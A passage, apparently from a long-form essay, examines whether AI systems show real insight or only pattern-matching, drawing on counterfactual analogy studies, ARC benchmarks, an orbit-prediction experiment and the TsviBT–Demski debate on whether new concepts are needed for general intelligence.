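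Small discoveries can be much quicker. King describes Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments, and revised its hypotheses. He considers it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge this way, years before current language models. Adam passed something like a prospective test, but it added facts within an existing framework.

Shalyt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of achievement in physics: new solutions and capabilities, such as weather predictions; new equations or laws, such as Kepler's; and new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as calculus or general relativity. As of July 2026, they had found AI discoveries of the first two kinds but none of the third. They think the hard part is judging which of many new ideas will be worth years of work, and physicists seldom write down how they do that. They don't blame a lack of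 creativity, and cite the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture as an example of an AI making a surprising choice.

Another possible explanation is that physics has run out of simple theories that anyone can test. Shalyt and colleagues suggest checking this with rediscovery tests and invented worlds. If AI systems succeed at both but still produce nothing comparable about the real world, the remaining theories may be too complicated or too hard to test. This would be a valuable result, but the argument works only if the earlier tests contained no hints. Systems that needed a well-chosen question to rediscover relativity could fail on new physics because nobody knows which question to ask.

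A recent attempt at new physics shows how long a prospective test could take. On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity, the unsolved problem of combining general relativity with quantum theory. He used about 400 million tokens working on it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the theory reproduces Einstein's equations at low energies and a known formula for the entropy of black holes. It also reports that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems caused by the AI, and that the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the project a "publicity stunt". Physicists already knew both of the results that the theory reproduces, and the model's training data presumably included them. To pass a prospective test, the theory would have to predict a measurement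 that nobody has made, and no experiment has yet distinguished between the theories of quantum gravity proposed decades ago.

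## How can insight be told apart from pattern-matching and analogy?

A correct answer doesn't show how someone reached it. A student who solves a geometry problem may understand the figure or may have seen the same problem last week, and could write the same solution either way. An AI could likewise produce a proof or hypothesis with or without understanding it. Withholding a breakthrough from the training data stops an AI from remembering the answer, but the AI may still have seen many similar problems. It could then answer by *pattern-matching*, which means relying on a problem's resemblance to earlier examples, without an understanding that still applies when that resemblance is gone.

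### Analogy in human thinking

Using resemblance can't be a fault in itself, because people do it all the time. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter titled a 2001 essay "Analogy as the Core of Cognition". Darwin explained natural selection by comparing it with breeding. If a breeder lets only the fastest dogs have puppies, later generations run faster, and Darwin argued that the struggle to survive has the same kind of effect in the wild.

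In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that a good analogy carries over the relations between things but not the features of the things themselves. The analogy between dog breeding and natural selection leaves out the kennels and the breeder's plan, but keeps the facts that offspring resemble their parents, that only some animals leave offspring, and that the population therefore changes. Gentner thought people prefer connected relations like these to isolated ones.

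A concept can be both an analogy and a real insight. The harder question is whether a system has picked up the relations behind a concept or only the surface features. Because the two usually occur together, researchers have to separate them on purpose.

### Changing the alphabet

One way to tell insight apart from pattern-matching and analogy is a *counterfactual task*, a familiar task with its rules or symbols changed so that remembered answers no longer work. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) started the best-known dispute about such tasks. In it, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 a kind of puzzle that Hofstadter had invented. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students on most types of puzzle, and Webb and his colleagues concluded that it could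 reason by analogy without special training. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the work with a different model and confirmed the result for another of the tasks, which uses grids of numbers.

Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3's training data might have included similar puzzles, so they shuffled the alphabet. Their version begins x y l k w.

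If q a h v changes to q a h m, what should k w b f change to? In this alphabet, m comes two places after v, so the last letter has to move two places forward. The letter two places after f is t, so the answer is k w b t.

There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to order 26 letters, far too many for any model to have memorised the answers to puzzles based on each one. A model that solves these puzzles must therefore have something more general than memorised answers. Failures are harder to interpret, and most of the dispute has been about them.

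Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tried this more systematically in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, and in some puzzles replaced the letters with symbols. Across all the puzzles, people got 75.3% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse when the letters were out of order, and worse still with symbols.

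Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled puzzles test counting as well as analogy, and that language models were known to be bad at counting. GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of their puzzles. When it could write and run code, it did about as well as people. When told not to run code, the same version solved only 22.5%. GPT-4 used code to look up each letter's position in the shuffled alphabet, but worked out the rule without it.

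Many of GPT-4's remaining errors were also reasonable. In one puzzle, x k l y w changes to x y l k w, and the solver has to change h r q a j in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet, which gives j r q a h. But swapping the second and fourth letters fits the example equally well and gives h a q r j. Valid alternatives like this made up 38% of GPT-4's errors, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

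Counting can't be the whole explanation, though. When Lewis and Mitchell asked the models to name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets, GPT-4 was right at least 93% of the time for every kind of alphabet. Puzzles that move one place seem to require no other counting. However, Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 could state the distance between two given letters only 10.8% of the time. It could move one place when told to, but often couldn't recognize a one-place move in the example.

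Identifying the relation in the example is a large part of solving an analogy, so the code helped with the analogy itself when it let GPT-4 identify a relation that it otherwise couldn't. An earlier version of the reply, by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), reports that on one type of puzzle with gaps of two places, GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong because it didn't use the code to measure the gap in the example and treated the gap as one.

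Webb and colleagues point out that people also solve strange problems by translating them into familiar ones, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks the code disqualifies GPT-4. GPT-4 most plausibly had a fairly general grasp of rules such as "move the last letter forward" but a poor grasp of order in an unfamiliar list.

A second study by the critics avoids the counting problem. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used number grids such as this one:

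| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | ? |

GPT-4 solved 81.0% of the grids when the missing number was in the bottom right corner, but only 47.7% when it could be anywhere in the grid. People scored 71.5% and 77.1%, respectively. GPT-4 could locate the gap in all nine positions of a test grid, so it hadn't misunderstood the layout. A gap at the end may be easier for a program trained to continue text. If so, GPT-4 was partly continuing a sequence and partly solving a grid, and the original test couldn't distinguish between the two.

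But replacing the digits with symbols barely affected GPT-4, which still scored 79.2%. People don't generalize perfectly either. When the letter puzzles included three extra complications, such as a reversed order or distracting letters, people's accuracy fell to 26.0%, not far above GPT-4's 19.5%.

### Children, and models with time to think

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, added children aged seven to nine to the comparison. Everyone solved the same five puzzles with ordinary letters, Greek letters and a list of keyboard symbols. The share of correct answers was:

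| | Ordinary letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |

All three models did better than the children with ordinary letters and worse than them with symbols. The children's scores didn't fall when they moved to a new alphabet, so the models' higher scores with ordinary letters don't show that they reasoned better than eight-year-olds. Claude 3.5 could name neighbouring items about equally well in all three lists, so ignorance of the new order doesn't explain its drop.

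The comparison was unfair to the models in one respect, because people could think before answering. Stevenson and colleagues let the models write at most ten tokens, so they had to answer almost at once, and Lewis and Mitchell also asked them for immediate answers. A person who had to name the letter two places after f in a shuffled alphabet without stopping to think would make mistakes too.

Reasoning models, which also get time to think, do better with some changes but not others. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025) reports how OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini did on number-grid puzzles. When the numbers ran up to 1,000 instead of 10, o1's accuracy fell only from 88% to 86%, but on the puzzles that needed arithmetic it fell from 79.7% to 68.2%. When the puzzles also contained irrelevant features and uncertain values, o3-mini's accuracy dropped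 to 17%, close to chance.

Some researchers doubt that reasoning in steps makes a model's abilities more general. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that a team at Arizona State University trained a model from scratch on simple letter shifts. Its step-by-step reasoning worked on problems close to its training data and broke down on others, and the team called such reasoning a "brittle mirage". But a model trained only on letter shifts had little chance to learn anything general. The result shows that step-by-step reasoning can be imitation, but doesn't establish that it is imitation in a large model.

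These models are all old now, and none fairly represents the systems of late 2026. But there is still a gap on a newer test, *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026), which uses analogies between subjects that look nothing alike. A puzzle might require the solver to see that coloured squares on a grid behave like a physical process such as water running downhill. People solved the puzzles reliably, while a range of language models did clearly worse. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues concluded that such distant analogies remain an open problem for these models.

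### Checking the rule as well as the answer

A solver can get the right answer for the wrong reason. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles. In each one, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set in which each puzzle depends on a basic idea such as "inside" or "above".

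Suppose a puzzle's rule is to delete the largest shape. In text form, each colour is a number from 0 to 9, and the largest shape might have the highest number in every example. A model that deletes the highest number would be right on the examples, and probably on the test, without using the idea of size.

In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger and colleagues (2025) asked for the rule behind each grid puzzle as well as the finished grid. When the puzzles were in text, the best models produced about as many correct grids as people did, but their rules relied on surface features more often than people's did. When the puzzles were images, the models produced far fewer correct grids, yet many of the rules they stated were right. Scoring only the grids overstated the models' abstract reasoning in text and understated it in images.

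The method has two weaknesses. First, the rule a model states may not be the one it used, just as a person's explanation of a hunch may be wrong. Second, a shortcut that fits every example is a valid rule, like swapping the second and fourth letters. People call it a shortcut because they share the puzzle-maker's sense of what matters. Adding an example in which the largest shape has a low number would show which rule the solver was using, without anyone having to judge its explanation.

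### Predicting orbits without the idea of force

In a scientific problem, researchers can ask whether a model has learned the law behind the data. Kepler could describe how the planets move. Newton explained it with a force between any two masses, m₁ and m₂, at a distance r:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant. This also covers falling apples and tides, which Kepler's laws don't.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict extremely well where a planet would go next. The researchers then gave it a small amount of extra training to predict the force on a planet. If the model had already organised its knowledge around something like Newton's law, it should have learned this easily, and its predictions should have matched the correct formula. Instead, they implied a bizarre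 formula that was different for each sample of solar systems.

The failure is striking because calculating the force takes little more than accurate predictions of position. If a body is at 0, 10 and 18 metres at one-second intervals, it moved 10 metres and then 8, so its acceleration is about −2 metres per second squared. Multiplying by its mass gives the force. The model predicted positions accurately enough for this calculation, but it evidently hadn't formed the concept of force.

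This is the clearest experimental case of a model predicting successfully without having the underlying concept. The result doesn't apply directly to large language models, because the orbit model was trained only on paths. Newton, by contrast, had pushed and pulled things all his life and had read Kepler and Galileo. The test also measures what a model can easily learn next, and more training on forces might have succeeded. Still, the result shows that a low error rate on a million orbits doesn't guarantee that the model contains anything like the concept of force.

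### Finding a hidden city

An earlier experiment, the unnamed-city study that made Demski expect real insights from language models, suggests the opposite. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. The model could then name the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning.

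The distance from one known city places the hidden city somewhere on a circle around the known one. A second distance usually narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third rules out one of them. The model also applied what it had worked out to a different kind of question from those in its training, which pattern-matching in the narrow sense wouldn't allow. Treutlein and colleagues found similar behaviour in other tasks. A model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unknown function could sometimes state the function's definition or calculate its inverse. These abilities were unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with more complicated structures.

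The two experiments are compatible because they set different problems. The language model already had the idea of Paris and only needed to work out which known place fitted the distances. The orbit model would have had to form the idea of force itself, because nothing in its training supplied it. Choosing the right existing idea is a real part of insight, and the hidden-city experiment is evidence that models can do it. Forming a new idea is harder, and the orbit study suggests that prediction alone may not produce one.

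### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a system can handle an unfamiliar environment. It consists of simple games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and how to win. The score depends on how efficiently the player does this, so trying everything is a poor strategy. People can solve all the games.

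When the ARC-AGI-3 games launched, the best score from a leading model was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

These scores differed because of the harness, the software that passes information between a model and the game. Astra got the lower score with the standard harness, which ARC Prize treats as the fair basis for comparing models. It got the higher score with a harness that had features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the record of earlier events that the model can consult.

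One explanation is that Astra could already work out the games, but with the standard harness it didn't retain what it had discovered. Its extra 37 points would then be like GPT-4's improvement when it could run code, and it would be fair to say that the whole system solves unfamiliar games about as well as people do. The other explanation is that OpenAI's engineers, by deciding what the model should keep and drop, had already done part of the thinking that the games are meant to test. Trying the same harness with other companies' models, and with very different new games, would help show which is right. If the harness helped everywhere, it would probably be a memory aid.

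Even a score of 62.7% makes it hard to argue that language models fail on anything outside their training data. But developers could build hundreds of practice games in the same style in six months, and the test would not be entirely new to a model trained on them. OpenAI says that Astra has saturated the test, and ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

A game score also doesn't show what a player takes from one game to the next. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) compares people and AI models that learn how causes and effects are connected in one environment, then enter another with the same hidden structure. People used what they had learned straight away and found their first solution faster. The models either didn't benefit or benefited only after exploring the new environment for a while. They seemed to have to match the new objects to roles from the first environment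 before they could use what they had learned, whereas people had an abstract plan before they started. This delay matters because a scientist who brings an old idea into a new field needs it at the beginning.

### Can language models jump?

All these tests measure how systems behave. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues from the history of physics that language models lack the kind of thinking that produces new theories. His argument uses three types of inference, which the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans:

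| Inference | What you know | What you conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white. These beans are from this bag. | These beans are white. |
| Induction | These beans are from this bag. These beans are white. | All the beans in this bag are white. |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white. These beans are white. | These beans are from this bag. |

Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion. Abduction is a guess at what would explain the facts, and Zahavy includes guesses that introduce a new rule. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

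1. Einstein must have reached general relativity by induction, deduction or abduction.
2. It wasn't induction, because there was hardly any data that Newton's theory failed to fit.
3. It wasn't deduction, because the theory's axioms were the starting points and didn't follow from anything else.
4. So it was abduction, and Einstein did it by imagining physical experiences, such as falling from a roof or standing in an accelerating box.
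5. Language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but they have only text and can't imagine physical experiences in this way.
6. So a language model couldn't have invented general relativity.

The second premise is largely right about the data. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that inertial and gravitational mass are equal. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which was off by 43 arcseconds per century. Mercury travels about 538 million arcseconds in a century, so Newton's theory was wrong by less than one part in ten million. A system that learned only by reducing its prediction errors about planets would have had almost no error left to reduce, and positing an extra planet would have been a simpler way to remove the rest than curving space.

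But a contradiction between theories can also show that something is wrong, just as errors about planets can. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, while special relativity doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy accepts that an AI could find contradictions of this kind by searching the literature, but replies that finding a fault isn't the same as fixing it. That is true, but a thinker who knows exactly which two theories clash has far fewer ideas to consider, so much less is left to the jump.

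How a system learned also doesn't necessarily limit what it can do afterwards. Language models learned to predict text, but they may be able to do things that prediction doesn't directly reward. Similarly, evolution didn't select humans for understanding gravity, but it produced brains that could understand it, including Einstein's.

The fifth premise is the weakest. Zahavy himself writes that ARC puzzles require an abductive leap, because two to five examples are too few for induction and no one states the rule. Models now solve nearly all the puzzles in the first version of ARC. The hidden city example also fits Peirce's pattern of abduction. The model inferred that the hidden city was Paris (the case) from the locations of the other cities (the rule) and how far away the hidden one was (the result). So language models can do abduction, and the premise has to be limited to abduction that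 relies on imagined physical experience.

Zahavy's evidence that this kind of imagination is necessary is mostly Einstein's own account of how he thought. That account can show that imagination is one way to reach general relativity, but not that it is the only way. Einstein had never stood in an accelerating box in empty space, so he imagined it by combining ordinary experiences of falling and being pushed, which people have described in writing many times. Calling language models "structurally incapable" of the jump assumes that these descriptions are not enough, which is the point in dispute.

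He limits the argument to the physical sciences, and suggests that something more abstract might take the place of experience in mathematics. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 therefore don't refute him directly. But if Shalyt and colleagues are right that the hard part is choosing which new idea to pursue, a model could make many jumps and still make no progress.

Zahavy thinks that AI needs a world model, such as Google DeepMind's Genie, which simulates a physical environment and lets the AI act in it. Researchers could test his fifth premise by giving two copies of a language model the same physics problem and letting only one experiment in a simulation. If only that copy found the new principle, it would be good evidence for the premise. A historical model that found the principle from text alone would refute it.

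### Tasks that are easy to check

TsviBT thinks impressions of AI are too favourable for a different reason. The short, clear tasks that developers use for training are also the easiest for people to judge, so he argues that training in effect selects for whatever looks impressive. If a model is poor at things whose quality only becomes visible after months of work, neither its training nor a quick conversation will reveal this.

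A tourist who has memorized fifty French sentences can sound fluent until the conversation moves beyond them. This seldom misleads anyone for long, because memorizing enough sentences to fool a French speaker is harder for a person than learning French. But for a model trained on a large part of the internet, memorizing answers may be easier than learning the concepts behind them.

Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a person. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of people who understand a subject pass a short test, and only 10% of those who don't understand it pass. A pass then multiplies the odds that a person understands the subject by nine. If 90% of models that understand the subject pass, but so do 60% of those that don't, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

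TsviBT also compares language models with search engines. A search engine can return a superb poem within a second, but nobody thinks it is a poet, because everyone knows that a person wrote the poem. It is much harder to trace where a language model's output came from.

TsviBT's argument implies that models will be strongest where success is easy to check, and this is roughly what has happened. Models have proved famous theorems, with proofs that a computer can verify, but it remains unclear whether they have formed any concept that mathematicians will use. The argument doesn't show that these successes are shallow, though. Training on exams can teach people a subject, and a proof that a computer can check is still a proof. TsviBT also expected models to do worse as tasks got longer, and they can now manage much longer tasks than they could when he wrote this.

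He would like people to be able to say that a model obviously doesn't understand something without first naming a task it will fail. Courts do infer intentions without a formal test, but experts' ratings of new ideas were rather unreliable, and there is no reason to think that impressions of understanding are more reliable. Tests that developers haven't trained for are a better answer to his worry. The grid with a moved gap, for example, revealed a weakness in GPT-4 that few people would have noticed in conversation.

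### A difference of kind or of degree?

If insight and pattern-matching were different in kind, researchers should be able to look inside a model and find one or the other. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with small Qwen and Gemma models. The researchers ran a model on two letter puzzles with the same starting letters but different rules, then copied one component's activity from the first run into the second. If the answer shifted towards the first puzzle's rule, that component helped carry the rule.

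A group of components in the model seems to work with abstract positions, such as "first item" and "second item", and only later fill in the actual letters. People who believe that models really reason would hope to find this sort of mechanism. It was already there when the model was given one example, but its effect grew with more examples, so it wasn't simply on or off.

The models' answers were also partly right. One rule replaces the first of three letters with the letter before it, so that b c d becomes a c d. After two examples, the Gemma model got the first letter right only 23.6% of the time, but got the unchanged last letter right every time. It had picked up only part of the rule, so neither "understands" nor "matches patterns" describes it well.

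It is easier to measure how far an ability transfers than to tell whether it is insight or pattern-matching. A model that has memorised answers fails as soon as the letters change. GPT-4 could handle new letters but not a new order, unless it had code. The children in Stevenson and colleagues' study handled a new order and new symbols, though not the hardest rules. In the causal experiment, people applied a structure to a new environment at once, while the models did so late or not at all. None of these differences marks a natural boundary between pattern-matching and insight.

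Zahavy could answer that such a scale may still have a limit, and that no amount of progress with letters and games shows that a model will get past it. We can't rule that out. But the limit would be a distance that no language model's ideas ever cover, however much training and computing power the model has. The distance that models' ideas do cover has grown too quickly in 2026 for anyone to say with confidence where it will stop.

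The same measure can apply to a new concept. Researchers could ask the system that proposed the concept to use it on a problem from a different field, or to drop one of its conditions and work out what still holds. They would have to give the same tasks to the people who proposed comparable concepts, because people don't see everything that follows from their ideas either. Gauss published his theorem about curved surfaces in 1827, and other people took almost ninety years to extend the idea to gravity.

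## Would passing such a test show general intelligence?

In TsviBT's demanding version of the adoption test, an AI passes if it makes new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, about as often. No AI is known to have done this. The argument that such a system would be generally intelligent runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence includes the ability to make new concepts where old ones fail.
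2. Specialists adopt concepts mainly because the concepts are useful.
3. Copying, luck and human sifting don't explain a steady supply of adopted concepts very well.
4. So a system with such a supply probably makes useful concepts itself, which is strong evidence that it is generally intelligent.

Even if the premises are true, passing such a test wouldn't prove that a system has general intelligence. Forming concepts might be only one part of general intelligence, and a system could have that part without the rest, just as a calculator can do arithmetic and nothing else. The less likely a narrower system is to pass, the stronger the evidence that a system that passes has general intelligence.

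### Does general intelligence need new concepts?

A passage in Mo Putera's online notebook explains that the "general" in AGI means "not specific" rather than "universal". An AGI faced with a hard problem might solve it, build a tool to solve it, or find a clever way to avoid it. This suggests an objection to the first premise, because a system good enough at building tools and avoiding hard problems might never need to form a concept of its own.

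But a system can't always get by without a new concept. One example is the problem of covering an 8 × 8 grid, with two opposite corners removed, using 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. A program that tries every arrangement will eventually find that none works, but on a 100 × 100 grid it would never finish. If the squares are coloured alternately black and white, every domino covers one square of each colour. The two missing corners have the same colour, so the remaining squares include more of one colour than the other, and the dominoes can't cover them all. This argument works for any grid with an even number of squares on each side. However fast it was, a system that tried every arrangement would get stuck at some size of grid unless it thought of colouring or an equivalent idea.

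### Fashion, luck and easy concepts

RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) treats a new conceptual idea as much better evidence of understanding than a successful calculation, because people can grasp the idea and build on it. But it also gives a reason to doubt that specialists adopt concepts mainly because they are useful: researchers judge each other's work partly by its beauty and by whether the topic is fashionable, especially in the less applied parts of mathematics and science.

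The objection that fashion sways researchers applies more to what they praise than to what they adopt, because a researcher who builds on a useless concept wastes months and will usually notice. In pure mathematics, though, a concept may count as useful because it helps to prove theorems that mathematicians find interesting, so fashion can still influence adoption. One remedy is to give more weight to uses in other fields, where people don't share the tastes of the field that introduced the concept. The argument also requires only that usefulness be the main reason for adoption. If fashion explained a third of all adoptions, a system with thirty adopted concepts would still have about twenty useful ones.

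Luck is easy to rule out if the system has to choose its best ideas before anyone else sees them. About 0.2% of the definitions from TsviBT's template program were valuable. If it picked ten at random, the chance that five or more were valuable would be less than one in a hundred billion. Making the system choose first also limits how much of its success could be due to people sifting through its output.

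A more serious objection is that useful concepts might be easier to find than people assume. When asked whether the first AI solutions to open Erdős problems had changed his mind, TsviBT said they had done so very little, but that he would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began to take lots of concepts directly from a model's reasoning and use them in further theory. He added that even this might be a poor category to judge by, because a system nowhere near general intelligence might be able to find many such concepts. A field might contain hundreds of minor but useful definitions that nobody has had time to write down, and an AI system could collect them all.

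Such a supply of concepts should differ from a good scientist's. The concepts would be small and close to existing ones, and the supply would run out once the system had worked through the field. Evaluators would therefore have to count the concepts and also compare how much other work comes to depend on each one.

### Concepts in only one field

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written debate with Abram Demski, TsviBT says that any performance by current AI is at most two of three things: interesting (novel and useful), superhuman (better than people), and general (based on understanding that applies across fields). AlphaZero's chess is interesting and superhuman, and grandmasters learned ideas from it, but AlphaZero can only play board games. Even if it had supplied a new chess concept every week for ten years, it would be no closer to general intelligence.

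Passing in one field is therefore not sufficient. It is unclear how many fields a system would need to pass in, because human scientists seldom contribute to more than one or two. But a chemist who has never had an idea in economics can learn economics, hold a conversation and plan a holiday. We already know that people have this breadth, but we have to test a machine for it separately, for example by moving it to a field its developers didn't prepare it for.

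### Search with a good checker

A very large search could also pass without general intelligence, if it had a reliable way to score concepts. Suppose a program invents definitions at random and keeps those that shorten a library of 1,000 computer-checked proofs. A definition that takes 50 lines to set up and shortens 100 proofs by 20 lines each saves 1,950 lines. With enough computing power, the program might find definitions that mathematicians would be glad to use, and it could pick its ten best by score. But it would not understand anything outside mathematics, and it might not understand mathematics either.

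Evolution is a real example of a search that produces good ideas without being intelligent. The inventor of Velcro got the idea from burrs that stuck to his dog. But he had to work out the principle himself, as the physicists did with Melvin's design, so evolution wouldn't get full credit in a well-run test.

The natural way to detect this kind of search is to test the system in a field where nobody can score ideas automatically. If it still forms new concepts there, it must have some judgement of its own. This would be a demanding requirement, since people also rely on experiments and proofs to find their mistakes. A fair test would compare the system with scientists who have the same feedback and can make the same number of attempts.

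If a system regularly formed new concepts in several unfamiliar fields, including some with no quick, easy way to check the results, that would be very strong evidence of general intelligence. If the concepts all came from one area of mathematics, they would mainly be evidence that the system is good at that area.

### People who never make an adopted concept

General intelligence also can't require passing the test, since almost nobody does. Nurses, lawyers and most scientists never introduce a concept that their field adopts. In the comments on the 2025 debate, one reader estimated that society must raise a few hundred to a thousand people to get one scientist, and perhaps a billion to get one person who noticeably advances a particular field. On that view, people may be asking an AI to do something that humans manage only through an enormous number of attempts.

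TsviBT replied that all children make concepts, apart from extreme cases such as a child born without a brain. He calls an idea *originary* if the person who has it worked it out instead of copying it. He thinks children form the concept of a chair largely by themselves and then attach the word they hear from adults. Their ideas aren't new to history, because earlier people had all the easy ones, but he thinks the process is roughly the same as a scientist's. He says language models don't learn this way.

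TsviBT gives no experiments to support this, but there is some evidence that children do more than copy. A child who says "goed" instead of "went" has probably never heard an adult say it, so she must have formed a rule for the past tense. However, simple neural networks trained on English verbs in the 1980s made the same kind of mistake, and few people would say that they constructed a world as a child does. If he is right, the difference has to be that children build more from less experience.

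The adoption test can't detect any of this. Nobody adopts a two-year-old's concept of a chair, because everyone already has that concept. The child would therefore score zero, the same as a dictionary, which forms no concepts at all. If making originary concepts is what matters for general intelligence, the adoption test measures it only in the rare cases where the concept is also new to everybody else and specialists need it.

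Another test would be to see what a system can form from very little human material. A commenter called Hänni suggested training an AI on no human text at all, giving it only the formal axioms of set theory, and asking it to prove Cantor's theorem, that a set always has more subsets than members. Suppose someone claims to have paired every member x of a set with a subset f(x) so that no subset is left out. Now collect all the members that don't belong to their own subset:

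D = {x : x ∉ f(x)}.

If D were the subset paired with some member d, then d would belong to D exactly when it didn't. That is impossible, so the pairing leaves out D. The proof is short, but it depends on thinking of D. TsviBT wasn't sure how impressed to be by this one theorem, since the step that needs a new idea might be surprisingly small. He would be much more surprised by a system that reinvented most of the definitions mathematicians use. Such a system might fail the adoption test because it contributed nothing that mathematicians lacked. It could still give better evidence of originary thinking than one adopted concept would.

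### Would existing concepts be enough?

People worry about whether AI can form new concepts partly because they want to know how dangerous it could become. TsviBT thinks this ability is a sign of a mind that could keep improving without an obvious limit, because such a mind can find new ways of finding things out. In the 2025 debate, he gave a less than 4% chance that the main AI companies' current research would lead to AGI by 2030. Demski initially gave a 50–60% chance that AI would be able to do almost anything better than people by then.

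TsviBT mainly argues that building general intelligence probably requires several ideas, and that there isn't strong evidence that researchers already have most of them. He compares predictions based on recent progress to seeing the number of horses pulling a carriage double repeatedly, from one to eight, and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only because people invented other kinds of engine.

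Several people answered that AI could become dangerous without inventing any concepts. A commenter on the 2023 essay argued that powerful new concepts are rare and spread slowly, so a system that used the concepts already in books skilfully enough could improve itself and far surpass people. Raemon thought AI mainly lacked persistence and better self-correction. TsviBT replied to the first commenter that models weren't skilled users of existing concepts either. He added that he saw the ability to make new concepts as a sign that a system had the properties he feared, and that he didn't regard the lack of new concepts as an obstacle to danger.

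Demski used the phrase "the deductive closure of human knowledge" for everything that follows from what people already know. He thought a system that could reach most of this would be dangerous even without creativity. But taken literally, the closure includes every theorem that anyone will ever prove from the present axioms. A new definition makes some theorems short enough to find, but it never adds a theorem to the closure, because you can always replace the defined word with its definition.

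Definitions can make a theory far shorter. Suppose a theory has thirty layers of definitions, and each definition uses the one below it twice. Writing the top one out in full takes 2²⁹, or more than 500 million, copies of the bottom one. The disagreement is therefore about how far computing power can make up for missing concepts, and how much of the useful closure can be reached from the concepts people already have.

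The results of 2026 suggest that a lot of it does. The Mathematical Association of America's *AI Solves an 80-Year-Old Erdős Problem* attributes the unit distance result to the model's working assumption that Erdős was wrong and its persistence in applying known approaches until one produced a counterexample. It adds that a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity. If so, persistence with old ideas can produce results that most people would have taken as signs of creativity. This is good evidence for the commenters' view in mathematics, but weaker evidence in fields where a system can't check each step.

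The most important field for this dispute is AI research. Demski thinks its main bottleneck has been turning ideas into working systems. A professor's plan for a new kind of AI might take generations of students thirty years to build. If AI could build it in a few weeks, people could try all the neglected ideas and see much sooner which ones work. AI wouldn't need to form any new concepts to do this, because the ideas could come from people.

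TsviBT doubted that this would more than double the speed of the research that matters. Elsewhere, he gave the example of a project with three parts, which take 50%, 25% and 25% of the time. If the project takes 100 days and AI cuts the first part from 50 days to 1, the whole project takes 51 days, about half as long. Cutting that part further, to a tenth of a day, saves less than one more day. If the remaining parts include having deep new ideas, the project's speed soon depends mostly on how long those ideas take.

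This is correct as arithmetic, but it assumes faster testing doesn't help people have ideas. Demski expects it would help, since researchers who get an answer in a week learn more than those who wait years. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), an online post, combines parts of both views. It predicts that today's type of model won't be transformative itself but will speed up the search for a better one, which might take two to ten years.

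Demski and TsviBT also disagreed about whether fixing one weakness after another would be enough. Mateusz, who had attended an earlier live debate between them, compared this to whack-a-mole and expected new weaknesses to keep appearing. Demski replied that AI developers can fail as often as they like and try again. Mateusz answered that all the weaknesses might share a source, which developers could leave untouched for years while they dealt with its effects. By the end of the debate Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30%, while TsviBT still saw no good argument that the models of 2025 were even slightly creative in the relevant sense.

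Neither side has clearly won this dispute, which limits what we can learn about risk from an adoption test. A pass would be alarming if TsviBT is right, but a system could become extremely dangerous without passing if Demski and the commenters are right.

### Moving the goalposts

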